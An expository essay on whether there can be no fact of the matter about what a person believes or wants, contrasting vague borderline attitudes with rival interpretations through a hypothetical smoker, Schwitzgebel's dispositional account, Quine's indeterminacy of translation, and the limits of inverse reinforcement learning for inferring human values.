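# Two kinds of indeterminacy in what people believe and want, and the limits of learning values from behaviour

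## Attitudes, behaviour and what it means to say there is no fact of the matter

Philosophers use the word "attitude" for a mental state with a content, such as believing that it will rain or wanting to stop smoking. Some philosophers of mind hold that there is sometimes no fact of the matter about what a person believes or wants. This contradicts the usual assumption that a person either has a given attitude or lacks it, even when nobody can tell which. These philosophers have two quite different reasons for their view, and the difference also matters in practice, because one branch of machine learning tries to work out what people want from what they do.

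Mara, a hypothetical smoker, says she wants to stop. Her evenings fall into ten equally common kinds, such as evenings alone at home, evenings out with friends who smoke, and evenings after a bad day at work. She refrains on six of these kinds and smokes on the other four, including evenings with friends who smoke. Anyone who knows her well can predict from the kind of evening whether she will smoke. Her dispositional profile is everything she is disposed to do, say, feel and infer, both on evenings that happen and on evenings that never will. Does she want to stop?

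Perhaps Mara half wants to stop. People who want to stop smoking typically say so, turn cigarettes down, and regret it when they lapse. Mara fits this pattern in what she says and on six kinds of evening, but breaks it on four. If she fits it too well for us to say she doesn't want to stop, but not well enough to say she does, she is an in-between case. The question of whether she wants to stop then has vagueness-based indeterminacy, meaning it lacks an answer for much the same reason that "Is he tall?" lacks one for a man of middling height.

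Or perhaps there are two complete descriptions of her mind. In the first, Mara always wants to stop smoking but gives in to a craving on four kinds of evening. In the second, she wants to smoke on exactly those four kinds of evening, does so, and talks of stopping because she believes her family likes to hear it. Each description gives a definite answer to whether she wants to stop, but the answers conflict. If both fit everything in her profile and do equally well by every standard for an account of a mind, nothing makes either of them the right one. This is interpretation-based indeterminacy.

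That condition is hard to meet. A pill that removes cravings should distinguish the two descriptions, since a woman who can't resist her cravings would take it and a contented occasional smoker would not bother. For both descriptions to fit her behaviour equally well, the family-pleasing one must also explain why she takes the pill, and then what she does in every further test.

### Why one action fits many explanations

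Both descriptions of Mara follow the ordinary way of explaining action, in which someone acts because she wants a certain result and believes that the action will bring it about. An observer sees only the action that the belief and the desire produce together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the standard example: a person who believes that it will rain takes an umbrella only if she also believes that it will keep the water off and does not want to get wet. Someone with the same belief about the weather who enjoys getting wet leaves it at home. A different belief can also lead to the same action if the desire differs to match. A woman carrying an umbrella may expect rain and dislike it, expect strong sun and burn easily, or be returning the umbrella to a friend.

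In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) showed 31 subjects a map on which a walker heads for a vegetarian café, turns off shortly before reaching it, and eats at a donut shop, although another donut shop was closer to his starting point. The subjects knew nothing about his tastes or what he knew of the town, and they explained his route in different ways. Some wrote that he had not known about the closer shop, some that he preferred the farther one, and some that he had set out for the café and given in to temptation. In a companion experiment, subjects learned that the walker knew the town and had already seen two trips suggesting that he liked the café. They rated temptation as the most plausible explanation.

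### Unknown, unsettled, and nothing to settle

Better information helped there, which is a reason to be careful with the phrase "no fact of the matter". Often an answer exists, but people don't know it because nobody has looked. The packet in Mara's coat, for example, holds a definite number of cigarettes, and anyone who counts them will know it.

In other cases the available evidence cannot settle the question. A standard DNA test on a cigarette end cannot show which of two identical twins smoked it, although one of them did. Philosophers call this underdetermination. It is always relative to a body of evidence, so a witness or a fingerprint on the filter might still show which twin it was.

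The last kind of question has no answer, and only this kind is indeterminate. For example, Shakespeare never gave Hamlet a blood group, so there is no fact about it for a scholar to discover, however much evidence they gather.

Underdetermination does not by itself establish indeterminacy. Two theories in physics may fit all the data, yet few people conclude that the physical world has no definite character. Noam Chomsky raised this objection to W. V. O. Quine's claim that there is no fact of the matter about the correct translation of a sentence. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Quine answered that Chomsky had missed the distinction between underdetermination and indeterminacy. Quine thought that only physical facts could make a translation correct, so if rival translations fit all the physical facts, there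 is no further fact about which one is correct. People who think that something else could make one translation correct will see only underdetermination here.

So if an observer has watched Mara for ten evenings and cannot choose between the two descriptions, that does not yet show whether there is a fact of the matter about which is correct. There is no fact of the matter only if her whole profile, and anything else that bears on what she wants, leaves the choice open. What else bears on it depends on what an attitude is.

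### Three views of what an attitude is

Philosophers have worked out the main views for belief first, and the versions for desire follow the same lines.

On the dispositional view, having an attitude consists in having the right pattern of dispositions, whatever mechanism produces them. Schwitzgebel (2022), in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, compares belief to a personality trait: people can match the profile of a belief more or less closely, just as they can match the profile of an extravert. In one of his examples, he once knew the surname of his college roommate's best friend, later could only pick it out from similar names, and eventually forgot it, with no precise moment at which he lost the belief. The view therefore leaves plenty of room for vagueness. It leaves less room for indeterminacy between rival descriptions, since both describe the same profile and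 the attitude consists in that profile. But most dispositionalists now mention other beliefs and desires when they specify the pattern for any one of them, so a choice between whole descriptions may still arise.

Interpretivists hold that a person's attitudes are whatever the best interpretation of her assigns to her. Byrne, who finds this view in Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, states it in *Interpretivism* as the claim that a person believes something if and only if a suitably informed Ideal Interpreter would be disposed to attribute that belief to her. On this view, no further fact could show the best interpretation to be mistaken. So if two incompatible interpretations tie for best, there may be no fact about which is correct, as Dennett and Davidson both accept. Byrne argues that the interpreter still isn't free to pick between them. If two physically identical people are in identical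 surroundings, she may not attribute a belief to one and deny it to the other, but should say that both indeterminately believe it. Interpretivism also allows for vagueness, because the single best interpretation of someone may describe her as a borderline case.

Representationalists take an attitude to be a stored internal state, a representation with the right content that can be used in reasoning and planning. Most philosophers of mind today accept most of this view, by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's estimate. It leaves the least room for indeterminacy of either kind. If Mara's mind holds a representation of giving up cigarettes in the way that makes it a desire, she wants to stop. If two descriptions fit her behaviour equally well, that is a case of underdetermination, and examining her internal states closely enough might resolve it. The view also leaves little room for vagueness.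 Schwitzgebel, who opposes it, remarks that representations cannot normally be half-stored, so representationalists tend to attribute two contradictory beliefs to a person who acts sometimes as if something were true and sometimes as if it were false. Conflicting desires are less strange than contradictory beliefs, since people often want incompatible things. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, reject Schwitzgebel's claim that only dispositionalism can deal with in-between cases. They have some room to do so, because a representation must play the right role as well as be stored, and one that guides Mara on six kinds of evening but not on four others may play that role only partly.

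### Inferring what people want from what they do

Economists and computer scientists have stated the observer's problem mathematically. A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probabilities of her actions, in every state she may be in. In Mara's case, the states are her ten kinds of evening, and her policy is to smoke in four of them and refrain in the other six. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state to represent what the agent wants. A perfectly rational agent follows the policy with the highest expected total reward, with later rewards usually counting for less.

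Reinforcement learning computes a good policy from a known reward function. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the reverse problem of finding the reward function behind behaviour that is already optimal. They also identified the main obstacle, which is that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. For example, Mara's policy is optimal if each of her actual choices scores 1 and each alternative scores 0, and it is still optimal if the scores are 2 and 0. Value learning has the wider aim of inferring what people want so that an artificial system can act on it.

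Instead of inferring a reward, a system could simply copy the policy, which researchers call behaviour cloning. This can work well as long as nothing changes. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the case of drivers who demonstrate their skill on a closed test track, for a car that will have to cope with city streets. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the general point that a cloned policy is tied to the conditions it was trained in, whereas a reward can in principle carry over to new ones. If Mara's town bans smoking in bars, she faces an eleventh kind of evening, which her old policy doesn't cover. Someone who knew what she wanted on the other ten could at least make a reasoned guess about what she would do.

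Economists have made such guesses for a whole country. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a study of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world. The rate has varied so little that past purchases alone cannot show what Danes would do under a low one. The economists used car owners' behaviour under the high tax to estimate what they want, then computed how people with those wants would act under other taxes. They found that cutting the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol would leave most citizens better off, bring in more revenue from cars and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. The largest published use of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers inferred route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes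 by 16 to 24 per cent.

A copy of someone's behaviour also cannot show what would make them "better off". *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, warns against using behaviour cloning to judge welfare, because cloning does not recover a reward. An assistant that copied Mara would order her cigarettes on four evenings in ten, which helps her if she wants to smoke on those evenings but works against her if she wants to stop. Evans and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a person smokes every day but wishes to quit, and point out that a model could predict this person's behaviour well and still fail to identify what the person values.

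Counting choices does not solve the problem either, though in Mara's case it would favour refraining by six to four. In another of their experiments, a walker ate at the donut shop on two trips and at the vegetarian café on one. A model that allowed for temptation gave a probability of 0.59 that he preferred the café. Of the 50 human subjects, 54 per cent agreed, plus or minus 7 points. That is close to an even split, so the experiment is weak evidence that people infer a preference for the café, but it is evidence against the assumption that people take whatever someone chooses most often to be what he wants most.

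A reward function brings these benefits only if it is the right one. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) reports that a copied policy can produce meaningless behaviour in a new environment. It also reports that planning with an arbitrary reward function from the set that fitted the expert's behaviour gave results that bore little relation to what the expert had done. Guarantees of something better depend on assumptions about the person. Villin and colleagues, for instance, assume in their main results that the expert acts optimally for one fixed reward, apart from a known degree of randomness. It is unclear whether Mara has one fixed reward, and if she does, she may not be acting optimally for it.

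Observing more evenings would help with ignorance, and observing new kinds of evening might help with underdetermination, but neither helps where there is no fact of the matter to find. A borderline desire might still leave a value learner with a narrow range of answers that all recommend similar help, whereas rival interpretations might recommend opposite actions, such as hiding the cigarettes or buying them. But rival interpretations might instead agree on most practical matters, while the possible answers in a vague case disagree. Which kind of indeterminacy limits value learning more depends on how each arises, and on how much indeterminacy the theorems about rewards actually establish.

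## Borderline attitudes: when a person's dispositions fit only in part

Among philosophers who hold the dispositional view, Eric Schwitzgebel has done the most to work out what follows when a person only partly fits the pattern of an attitude. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2000) begins with stereotypes, meaning clusters of properties that people tend to associate with a thing. The stereotype of a tiger includes four legs and stripes, but a three-legged tiger is still a tiger. In a dispositional stereotype, all the properties are dispositions. The stereotype of a hot temper, for example, includes snapping at small provocations and taking a long time to cool off.

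Schwitzgebel's main example is the belief that there is beer in the fridge. Some dispositions in its stereotype are behavioural, such as going to the fridge when one wants a beer. Others are phenomenal, meaning dispositions to have certain conscious experiences, such as surprise at finding the fridge empty. The rest are cognitive, such as a readiness to conclude that there is beer in the house. To have the belief is to match this stereotype to an appropriate degree and in appropriate respects. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. Even inward assent to a sentence isn't sufficient, because people sometimes assent to sentences they don't really understand.

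On Schwitzgebel's account, Mara's attitude consists partly of phenomenal and cognitive dispositions, including whether she enjoys the cigarette and whether she feels relief when the shop has run out. An observer who logs only the evenings on which she smokes learns neither of these things.

### When a lapse doesn't count

The dispositions in a stereotype hold only if all else is equal. In Schwitzgebel's example, Joe knows there is beer in his fridge but is too stingy to offer any to a thirsty guest or admit he has it. We would still say Joe believes he has beer, because his stinginess excuses the missing behaviour. A blackout would also excuse it, as would a bomb that would go off if he spoke. But if Joe denied having beer when he understood the question, was under no outside pressure and had no wish to deceive, that would count against the belief.

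Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone can write down a rule for telling excuses from real departures, but he says that people weigh how wide a range of circumstances the departure covers and how much those circumstances matter. In a later paper, *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, he adds that there must be some limit on what counts as an excuse, since otherwise an excuse could rescue any claim about anyone's dispositions.

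If Mara had smoked only once, because a gunman ordered her to, she would still clearly want to stop. Her actual lapses are harder to excuse. They occur on four of her ten kinds of evening, and evenings with friends are a significant part of life. A craving may excuse some of these lapses, and a reader who thinks it excuses them all would conclude that she clearly wants to stop. The rest of this section assumes that it does not excuse them all.

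### Why there is nothing more to find out

Juliet, the best known of Schwitzgebel's examples, is a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence on race and intelligence and argues sincerely that all races are equally intelligent. But when she looks over a new class, the black students never look bright to her. A good comment from one of them surprises her more than the same comment from a white student would. The bias affects her grading, and when she helps hire an office manager, she needs more evidence to be convinced by a black applicant than by a white one. She may know all this about herself and be trying to change.

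Whether to say that she believes the races are equally intelligent depends on who needs to know and why. "Yes" is good enough for someone who wants to know which side she will take in a debate, but "no" is a fairer answer for a black student deciding whether to take her course. Schwitzgebel thinks neither answer is right as a general description, and that an accurate one would say in which respects she fits the stereotype of someone with that belief and in which she doesn't. He compares her to a computer that hardly ever crashes except just after a print job. It is stable enough for a child who wants to play games on a plane, but not for a friend who has to print a dissertation. Someone who knows exactly when it crashes already knows all there is to know about whether it is stable.

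If believing something is just matching a cluster of dispositions well enough, then a complete list of Juliet's dispositions contains everything that could make it true that she believes it. There is no inner store of beliefs to check as well. "There are no further facts to report," as Schwitzgebel puts it. Partial fit can therefore leave no fact of the matter about whether she believes it. Schwitzgebel claims we could know everything about such a person and still be unable to sort her into believers or non-believers, and he says explicitly that this is not an argument from ignorance.

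His other cases show that a profile can split in very different ways. Geraldine's son smokes marijuana. She sincerely denies it to a friend over lunch, but sees through the boy's own denials when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes. Ellen, who learned Spanish at school, agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine, but correctly uses words like "anarquista" as masculine when she needs to. Kaipeng has accepted the Stoics' arguments that death is not bad, but trembles on the battlefield. Ben reads that a bridge on his way to work is closed, but drives towards it the next two mornings. Ellen would correct her mistake after a moment's thought, whereas Kaipeng already knows about his conflict and can't get rid of it.

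The argument depends on its first premise, that believing consists in matching a stereotype. Schwitzgebel defends this premise as a more useful way to define belief, not as a discovery about what belief really is. He thinks a definition that counts Juliet as a clear believer in equality makes it too easy for people to think themselves free of prejudice. A philosopher who defines belief differently may therefore disagree with him that there is no fact about whether Juliet believes in equality.

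### Confidence, content and attitude

A borderline belief differs from a middling degree of confidence, though the two are easily confused. Someone unsure about an election may be 60 per cent confident that a candidate will win, and she will be about equally hesitant whenever the subject comes up. Geraldine, by contrast, is quite sure at lunch that her son doesn't smoke and quite sure at two in the morning that he does. If her confidence that he smokes is 0.1 in the first setting and 0.9 in the second, the average of 0.5 doesn't describe her in either.

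The two can still overlap. As a person's confidence falls, she hesitates more before asserting something and is less surprised if it turns out false, so she fits the stereotype of the believer less well. Keefe (2026), in *Belief, Certainty and Vagueness*, argues that belief requires a fairly high degree of confidence but that no sharp line marks how high. A person near that blurred line is a borderline believer because of her confidence. Keefe adds that confidence can't be the only factor. Whether some grains make a heap depends on their arrangement as well as their number, and belief may likewise depend on several things. Schwitzgebel's slow forgetting of a surname is one of her examples.

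Desires vary in strength, as beliefs vary in confidence. A man might have a weak but entirely clear wish to stop smoking, which shows mildly in everything he does. Mara, by contrast, acts and talks like someone with a strong wish in some settings and like someone without it in others.

The content of an attitude can also be vague. In a footnote, Moore and Botterill mention a person who is aware that a few drops of water are falling but doesn't know whether this counts as rain. It may be unclear whether she believes that it is raining, but only because "rain" is vague, since her view of the drops is definite. Keefe (2026), in *Vague beliefs and reasoning*, separates vague contents from vagueness in belief as a kind of mental state, and holds that vagueness of the second kind is pervasive and takes many forms. Mara's desire could be vague in one of these ways without the other. She might clearly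 want to stop smoking although nobody could say whether one puff at a wedding would count as failing to stop. Or she might be a borderline case of wanting something precise, such as never again buying a packet of cigarettes.

### From belief to desire

Schwitzgebel says much less about desire, but his account extends to it easily. He describes a woman who greatly enjoys ice cream on some occasions and detests it on others, with no excuse such as grief or being full of sweets. People will press her to say whether she really likes it, but there may be no yes-or-no answer. The stereotype for wanting to stop smoking would include behavioural dispositions, such as refusing cigarettes and throwing away the packet; phenomenal ones, such as feeling regret after a lapse; and cognitive ones, such as noticing that a new clinic might help.

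Extending the account from belief to desire is complicated because desires can conflict without contradiction. Schwitzgebel holds that nobody can clearly believe something and clearly believe its opposite, because no one's dispositions could match both stereotypes well. But in Harry Frankfurt's picture, which Schwitzgebel mentions, a smoker may desire a cigarette and at a higher level repudiate that desire. So a cigarette on Friday doesn't by itself show that Mara's wish to stop is less than complete. Schwitzgebel thinks some cases of weakness of will, in which people act against their own judgement, are in-between cases, but he doubts that all are. The in-between ones are those where the weak responses occur in a broad range of conditions and include judgements that take for granted what the person outwardly rejects. By that test, if Mara spends her four smoking evenings wishing she had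 stayed at home, her desire to stop looks clear and her will weak. If she plans the next such evening around where one can smoke, the desire itself looks partial.

Comparing beliefs to personality traits raises a problem that has troubled Schwitzgebel himself. If both are just patterns of disposition, it is unclear why a mixed pattern should be a fault in a belief but not in a trait. Someone can be outgoing in some settings and shy in others without anything being wrong, but someone who is disposed to treat the Earth as the third planet from the sun on some days and as the fourth on others has made some kind of mistake.

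Part of Schwitzgebel's answer is that the contrast is less sharp than it looks. Someone who loved the thought of parties only when the wall beside him was beige would also strike us as odd, and moderate confidence is a rational way of being in between. He adds that stable beliefs are useful because they let evidence guide action, and a person with splintered beliefs loses that benefit. He has not been certain that these answers are enough. Desire seems to fall between the two. In his early paper, Schwitzgebel says that the stereotypes for desires are governed less by the strict demands of reason, and more by social pressure, than the stereotypes for beliefs. Mara isn't irrational just because what she likes varies with the company. But she wastes money if she buys nicotine patches on Monday and cigarettes on Friday, and her family will want her to make up her mind.

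### Where the line falls

Philosophers disagree about what vagueness is, and each main theory describes a borderline desire differently. Suppose Mara's whole profile fits the stereotype of wanting to stop to degree 0.6, where 1 is a perfect fit, and ordinary usage permits any cut-off from 0.5 to 0.7. Each permitted cut-off is a sharpening, a way of making "wants to stop" precise that competent speakers could accept.

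Supervaluationists count a statement as true if it is true on every sharpening, false if it is false on every sharpening, and otherwise neither. "Mara wants to stop" is neither, because it is true on cut-offs from 0.5 to 0.6 and false on higher ones. "Mara either wants to stop or doesn't" is true, because it is true on every cut-off. If her brother fits the stereotype to degree 0.65, it is also true that he wants to stop if she does.

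Keefe, who defends this theory, points out that the ancient paradox of the heap arises for belief. In a row of smokers, each might fit the stereotype by 0.01 less than the one before. The paradox rests on the plausible premise that if any one of them wants to stop, so does the next. If the first wants to stop, it follows that the last, who loves smoking and has never thought of stopping, does too. The supervaluationist rejects the premise without having to say where the line falls, because on each sharpening it fails for one pair of neighbours, though not for the same pair on every sharpening.

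Degree theorists allow statements to be partly true. One natural rule lets the truth of "Mara wants to stop" rise steadily from 0 at a fit of 0.5 to 1 at a fit of 0.7. Her fit is 0.6, so the statement is true to degree (0.6 − 0.5) / (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.5. In the most common version of the theory, "not" subtracts a value from 1, "or" takes the higher of two values and "and" takes the lower. Both "she wants to stop or she doesn't" and "she wants to stop and she doesn't" are then only half true. Critics object that the first is plainly true and the second is a contradiction. However, smokers asked whether they want to stop sometimes answer "I do and I don't", which may give the theory some support.

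Epistemicists hold that there is exactly one correct cut-off and that nobody can know where it is. If it is at 0.58, Mara wants to stop, and if it is at 0.63, she doesn't. On this view, there is a fact about whether she wants to stop, and what looked like vagueness-based indeterminacy is a kind of ignorance. Complete knowledge of her dispositions wouldn't remove it, because we still wouldn't know exactly where the cut-off for "wants" is. So the claim that borderline attitudes involve no fact of the matter depends on a view of vagueness as well as a view of attitudes.

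The range from 0.5 to 0.7 is suspiciously exact. Suppose nobody can settle whether the highest permitted cut-off is 0.7 or 0.71. A smoker who fits to degree 0.705 clearly wants to stop if it is 0.7, but is a borderline case if it is 0.71. It is therefore unclear whether he is a borderline case, which philosophers call higher-order vagueness. Mara is in the middle of the range, so she remains a borderline case wherever its edges are drawn. Schwitzgebel expects higher-order vagueness. He shows how a defender of ordinary two-valued logic could restate his view by counting "she believes it" as false in all in-between cases, but remarks that this won't avoid vagueness for long, because some people will fall between clearly believing and in-between believing. To accommodate this, the supervaluationist must admit that "permitted" is vague, the degree theorist must explain why a statement about Mara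 should be true to degree 0.5 exactly, and the epistemicist must add more hidden lines.

Using a single number also simplifies Schwitzgebel's account, in which profiles vary along many dimensions and which of them matter most depends on who is asking and why. Two smokers could both score 0.6, one because she talks of stopping but goes on smoking, the other because he scoffs at the idea but hardly ever smokes. If the dimensions are separate, a sharpening has to set the weight of each one as well as the cut-off. Mara might pass under a sharpening that gives most weight to what she says and fail under one that gives most weight to what she does on Fridays.

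### Would degrees of belief do the job?

In *«In-Between Believing» and Degrees of Belief*, Darrell Rowbottom (2007) considers three of Schwitzgebel's earliest cases and thinks that philosophers can describe such people without in-between states. Roshini, a schoolteacher, lists the prime numbers correctly but gives a definition that would include the number 1. Rowbottom says that she has inconsistent beliefs, as clever people often do. Antonio feels sure in church that a divine force guides the world, but feels otherwise elsewhere. Rowbottom replies that strength of feeling is a poor guide to belief, citing Frank Ramsey's remark that nobody feels strongly about what he takes for granted. The third case is a fading memory of a name. Rowbottom objects that even a man who knows a name perfectly well would fail to recall it when blind drunk, so if recall that varies with the circumstances made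 a belief in-between, every belief would be in-between.

The objection about drink is the weakest of these. Schwitzgebel's account allows a general shutdown of the mind as an excuse, but the man who is slowly forgetting is sober and trying to remember. The treatment of Roshini is more persuasive, but it doesn't apply to Juliet, who has noticed her inconsistency and still can't remove it.

Rowbottom proposes that a person's degree of belief may depend heavily on context. It may be 0 given some background information and 1 given other information, and if only the person's mood changes, it may just be unstable. Schwitzgebel replies that this leaves no way to describe a person's attitude overall, such as what Juliet believes about race while she is mowing her lawn and thinking about nothing in particular. He adds that she can show both sides of her attitude at once, for instance by giving too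 low a mark to a black student's essay on racial equality while agreeing with its conclusion.

Rowbottom's later paper, *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?*, answers both points. While Juliet is on her lawn, she may have a definite degree of belief that changes only when something triggers it, such as meeting a black student. As for the essay, she may be wrong about her own degree of belief, or it may be fluctuating too fast for anyone to notice. Rowbottom claims only that shifting is a serious possibility in some of these cases, and he admits that the rival accounts are hard to tell apart by their observable consequences.

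That admission narrows the dispute considerably, especially as Rowbottom also allows that a degree of belief may itself be a disposition. Both philosophers could agree on everything Juliet will do and still differ over whether the belief she has on the lawn counts as what she believes. Schwitzgebel seems to have the stronger position, because people usually ask what someone believes in order to know what she will do when it matters, and Juliet's belief on the lawn doesn't predict how she will mark. A shifting account of Mara has the same problem. On that account, she can want to stop on Mondays and not on Fridays, but a doctor deciding on Wednesday whether to prescribe a long course of treatment needs to know what she wants on both days.

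Rowbottom raises two further objections. In the first, a man skates warily on thin ice and shudders at it, but never warns anyone and never contradicts people who call it safe. His profile is mixed, yet he may be a prankster who is certain that the ice is thin and hopes to see somebody fall in. Schwitzgebel accepts the example but holds that this hope excuses the man's silence, so he still clearly believes the ice is thin. Rowbottom also asks how anyone could measure what proportion of a stereotype a person matches if the stereotype has no fixed number of dispositions. Schwitzgebel can accept this, since he speaks of proportions only roughly and leaves the verdict to judgement, but it is a serious objection to treating Mara's 0.6 as a measurement.

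### Do attitudes have stereotypes at all?

Moore and Botterill reject the account's basic assumption that beliefs have typical effects. They argue that most don't, because what a person does because of a belief depends on everything else they believe and want. Someone who believes that it is half past six in the morning may leap out of bed or go back to sleep, and may do something else entirely at an airport or on a battlefield. The belief that Napoleon died on St Helena has hardly any effect except when someone answers a quiz question. The belief that there is beer in the fridge seems to have typical effects only because so many people want beer. Moore and Botterill think that dispositions are evidence of a belief that causes them. They compare defining a belief by its typical effects to defining the distance between two towns by how long various vehicles take to cover it.

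Schwitzgebel can include "if she wants to catch a train" in the stereotype because he isn't trying to define belief without mentioning other attitudes. Moore and Botterill reply that the list of such conditions would then be endless. Cognitive dispositions are less vulnerable to this objection, since a man who thinks it is half past six will conclude that it isn't yet seven, whatever he wants. Still, the objection has force against stereotypes for belief. It has less force against the desire in Mara's case, because people who want to stop smoking show it in recognisable ways even when their other desires are quite different.

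The objection doesn't rule out borderline attitudes either. Moore and Botterill explain Schwitzgebel's cases by underlying mental states and processes. The forgotten name is still stored but hard to retrieve, and Antonio has two conflicting beliefs, one active in church and the other in debate. Ben, half asleep, may have failed to retrieve his new belief about the bridge and so acted from habit. But they also say that having a representation doesn't settle what the person herself really believes, and they are comfortable with some vagueness on that question.

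Sophie Archer rejects the vague view more firmly. In *Why 'believes' is not a vague predicate*, Archer (2018) holds that a person like Juliet believes exactly what she says she believes, and also has an implicit attitude that conflicts with it. Archer takes belief to be what one regards as true, and argues that the vague view cannot account for how things look to someone deliberating about what to believe. Schwitzgebel replies to philosophers who likewise side with Juliet's sincere judgement that they divide the mind too neatly. Habits respond to evidence, as when someone starts parking in a new place and soon turns the right way on leaving the office, while people often cling to their considered opinions against the evidence. This is a good reply to the claim that only reflective judgement is rational enough to count as belief, but it doesn't quite answer Archer's point about deliberation.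 When Juliet considers whether the races are equally intelligent, she looks at the evidence, and it does not leave her halfway between believing that they are and not believing it.

On Archer's kind of diagnosis, Mara would have one clear desire, the one she avows, and something else would make her smoke. A representationalist can go further and say she has two clear desires, one to stop and one to smoke with her friends. But the family who hear her talk of stopping already know that she is pulled both ways, and they are asking what she wants on balance. If her desire to stop is stronger on six kinds of evening and her desire to smoke on four, that question may have no sharp answer, even though both desires are clear.

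## Rival interpretations: when several complete accounts of a mind fit equally well

The philosophers in that debate mostly agree about what Mara does and feels, but disagree about whether "wants to stop" is the right description of it. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine came to the idea that there may be no fact of the matter through a puzzle about translation instead. In his puzzle, two people may each write a complete, workable dictionary for the same speaker, and the dictionaries conflict even if the words are precise.

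### A dictionary from nothing

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagines a linguist among people whose language no outsider has ever learned. A rabbit runs past and a man says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "Lo, a rabbit". Once she has worked out his words for yes and no, she can test her guess by asking "Gavagai?" in front of other animals. He says yes to a rabbit of a different colour and no to an owl. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quine allowed her no other kind of evidence, because he thought there was nothing more to meaning than what people's behaviour reveals in observable circumstances.

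A colleague of hers translates the same word, "gavagai", as "undetached rabbit-part". Wherever there is a rabbit, there is also an undetached part of one, so the man's answers fit both translations. The linguist could try to decide between them by pointing to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and asking him whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A yes would suggest that he means the whole animal, but only if she has translated his phrase for "is the same as" correctly. Her colleague can translate that phrase as "is part of the same rabbit as", which also makes yes the right answer. Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor have tried to develop this sort of objection to the rival translation further. Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard think it will always fail, because a translator can adjust the rest of the dictionary to match.

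Philosophers call this the inscrutability of reference, meaning that no fact settles which things a speaker's words pick out. Nimtz (2005) notes that it is supposed to arise even without any vagueness or ambiguity. It makes little difference to what people want. If Mara's word "cigarette" referred to undetached cigarette-parts, the shop assistant would still hand her the same packet.

### Is translation worse off than physics?

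"Gavagai" is true on either dictionary when a rabbit is present. In "On the Reasons for Indeterminacy of Translation" (1970), Quine made the stronger claim that a whole sentence may be true on one acceptable translation and false on another.

Quine's argument begins with science, where no experiment tests a hypothesis in isolation. A physicist whose prediction fails can give up the hypothesis, or keep it and blame the instruments, and each choice leads to a different overall theory that fits the data. Quine concluded that more than one total theory of the world would fit all possible observations.

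Suppose the linguist and her colleague both accept one of these theories, A, and set out to translate a foreign physicist's theory. They match his observation sentences to their own by noting when he assents to them. His more theoretical sentences have no such direct link to observation. The linguist translates these so that he believes A, while her colleague translates them so that he believes B, which fits the same observations but which both translators find too odd to accept. Some of the physicist's sentences are then true on one translation and false on the other.

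Chomsky thought that this left translation no worse off than any other science. Quine replied that translation remains indeterminate even after someone has chosen a physical theory. For a physicist who accepts A, the theory settles the average speed of the molecules in a kettle, and that settles the kettle's temperature. But the two translators, who also accept A and all the physical facts it includes, can still disagree about what the foreign physicist believes. The indeterminacy of translation, Quine wrote, "withstands even … the whole truth about nature". He also held that the physical facts fix all the facts, so he concluded that there is nothing for a translation to be right about.

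This reply assumes that no physical fact favours one translation over the other. The facts Quine had in mind were about behaviour, chiefly about when people assent, and someone who sides with Chomsky may suspect that facts about the speaker's brain would favour one translation. Robert Kirk made the related objection that Quine's conclusion doesn't follow unless he assumes from the start that facts about assent are the only facts about translation, and if he assumes that, he doesn't need the argument about rival physical theories. Kirk seems to be right that Quine's case depends mostly on this assumption. Quine gives people who think meaning is wholly a matter of behaviour a good reason to accept indeterminacy, but he gives others a much weaker one.

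### Solving for belief, desire and meaning together

Quine never claimed that translation was impossible in practice. If a translation keeps making people say silly things, he advised, the translator should suspect the dictionary before the people. Neil Wilson had called a similar maxim the principle of charity in 1959. Quine's student Donald Davidson gave the principle a much larger role.

Davidson's interpreter wants to know both what a speaker believes and what his words mean. A man says "Es regnet" partly because of what those words mean in his language and partly because of what he believes about the weather. If the interpreter knew either, she could work out the other, but she starts with neither. Davidson (1974), in *Belief and the basis of meaning*, concludes that she has to work out both together, and looks to decision theory for a model. Decision theorists have a similar problem,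 since a person's choice between two bets depends on both how much she wants the prizes and how likely she thinks she is to win them.

Desire is a third unknown. When Mara tells her mother "I'm going to stop", an interpreter has to consider what she means by "stop", whether she believes what she says, and what she wants to achieve by saying it.

The interpreter starts from charity, the requirement to interpret a person as largely rational, with largely true beliefs and intelligible desires. If it is raining when the man speaks, the interpreter assumes that he believes it is raining, takes his words to mean that, and checks the guess against what he says on other occasions. Quine's translator tries to interpret as many of the speaker's sentences as possible as true, but Davidson cares more about making the speaker intelligible, which sometimes requires attributing a false belief. For example,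 a woman carrying an umbrella under a cloudless sky is easier to understand if the interpreter assumes she believes a mistaken forecast of rain.

Without charity, far too many interpretations would fit. Someone could claim that Mara detests tobacco but mistakes every cigarette she lights for a stick of incense, and then attribute to her whatever other beliefs make the claim fit everything she does.

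Some philosophers deny that charity is more than a useful habit. McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, argues that if ascribing beliefs required charity, traditional doubts about whether there is an external world could not arise, a consequence he finds absurd. If he is right, charity may still help an interpreter guess well, but it is harder to see how it could be part of what makes an interpretation correct.

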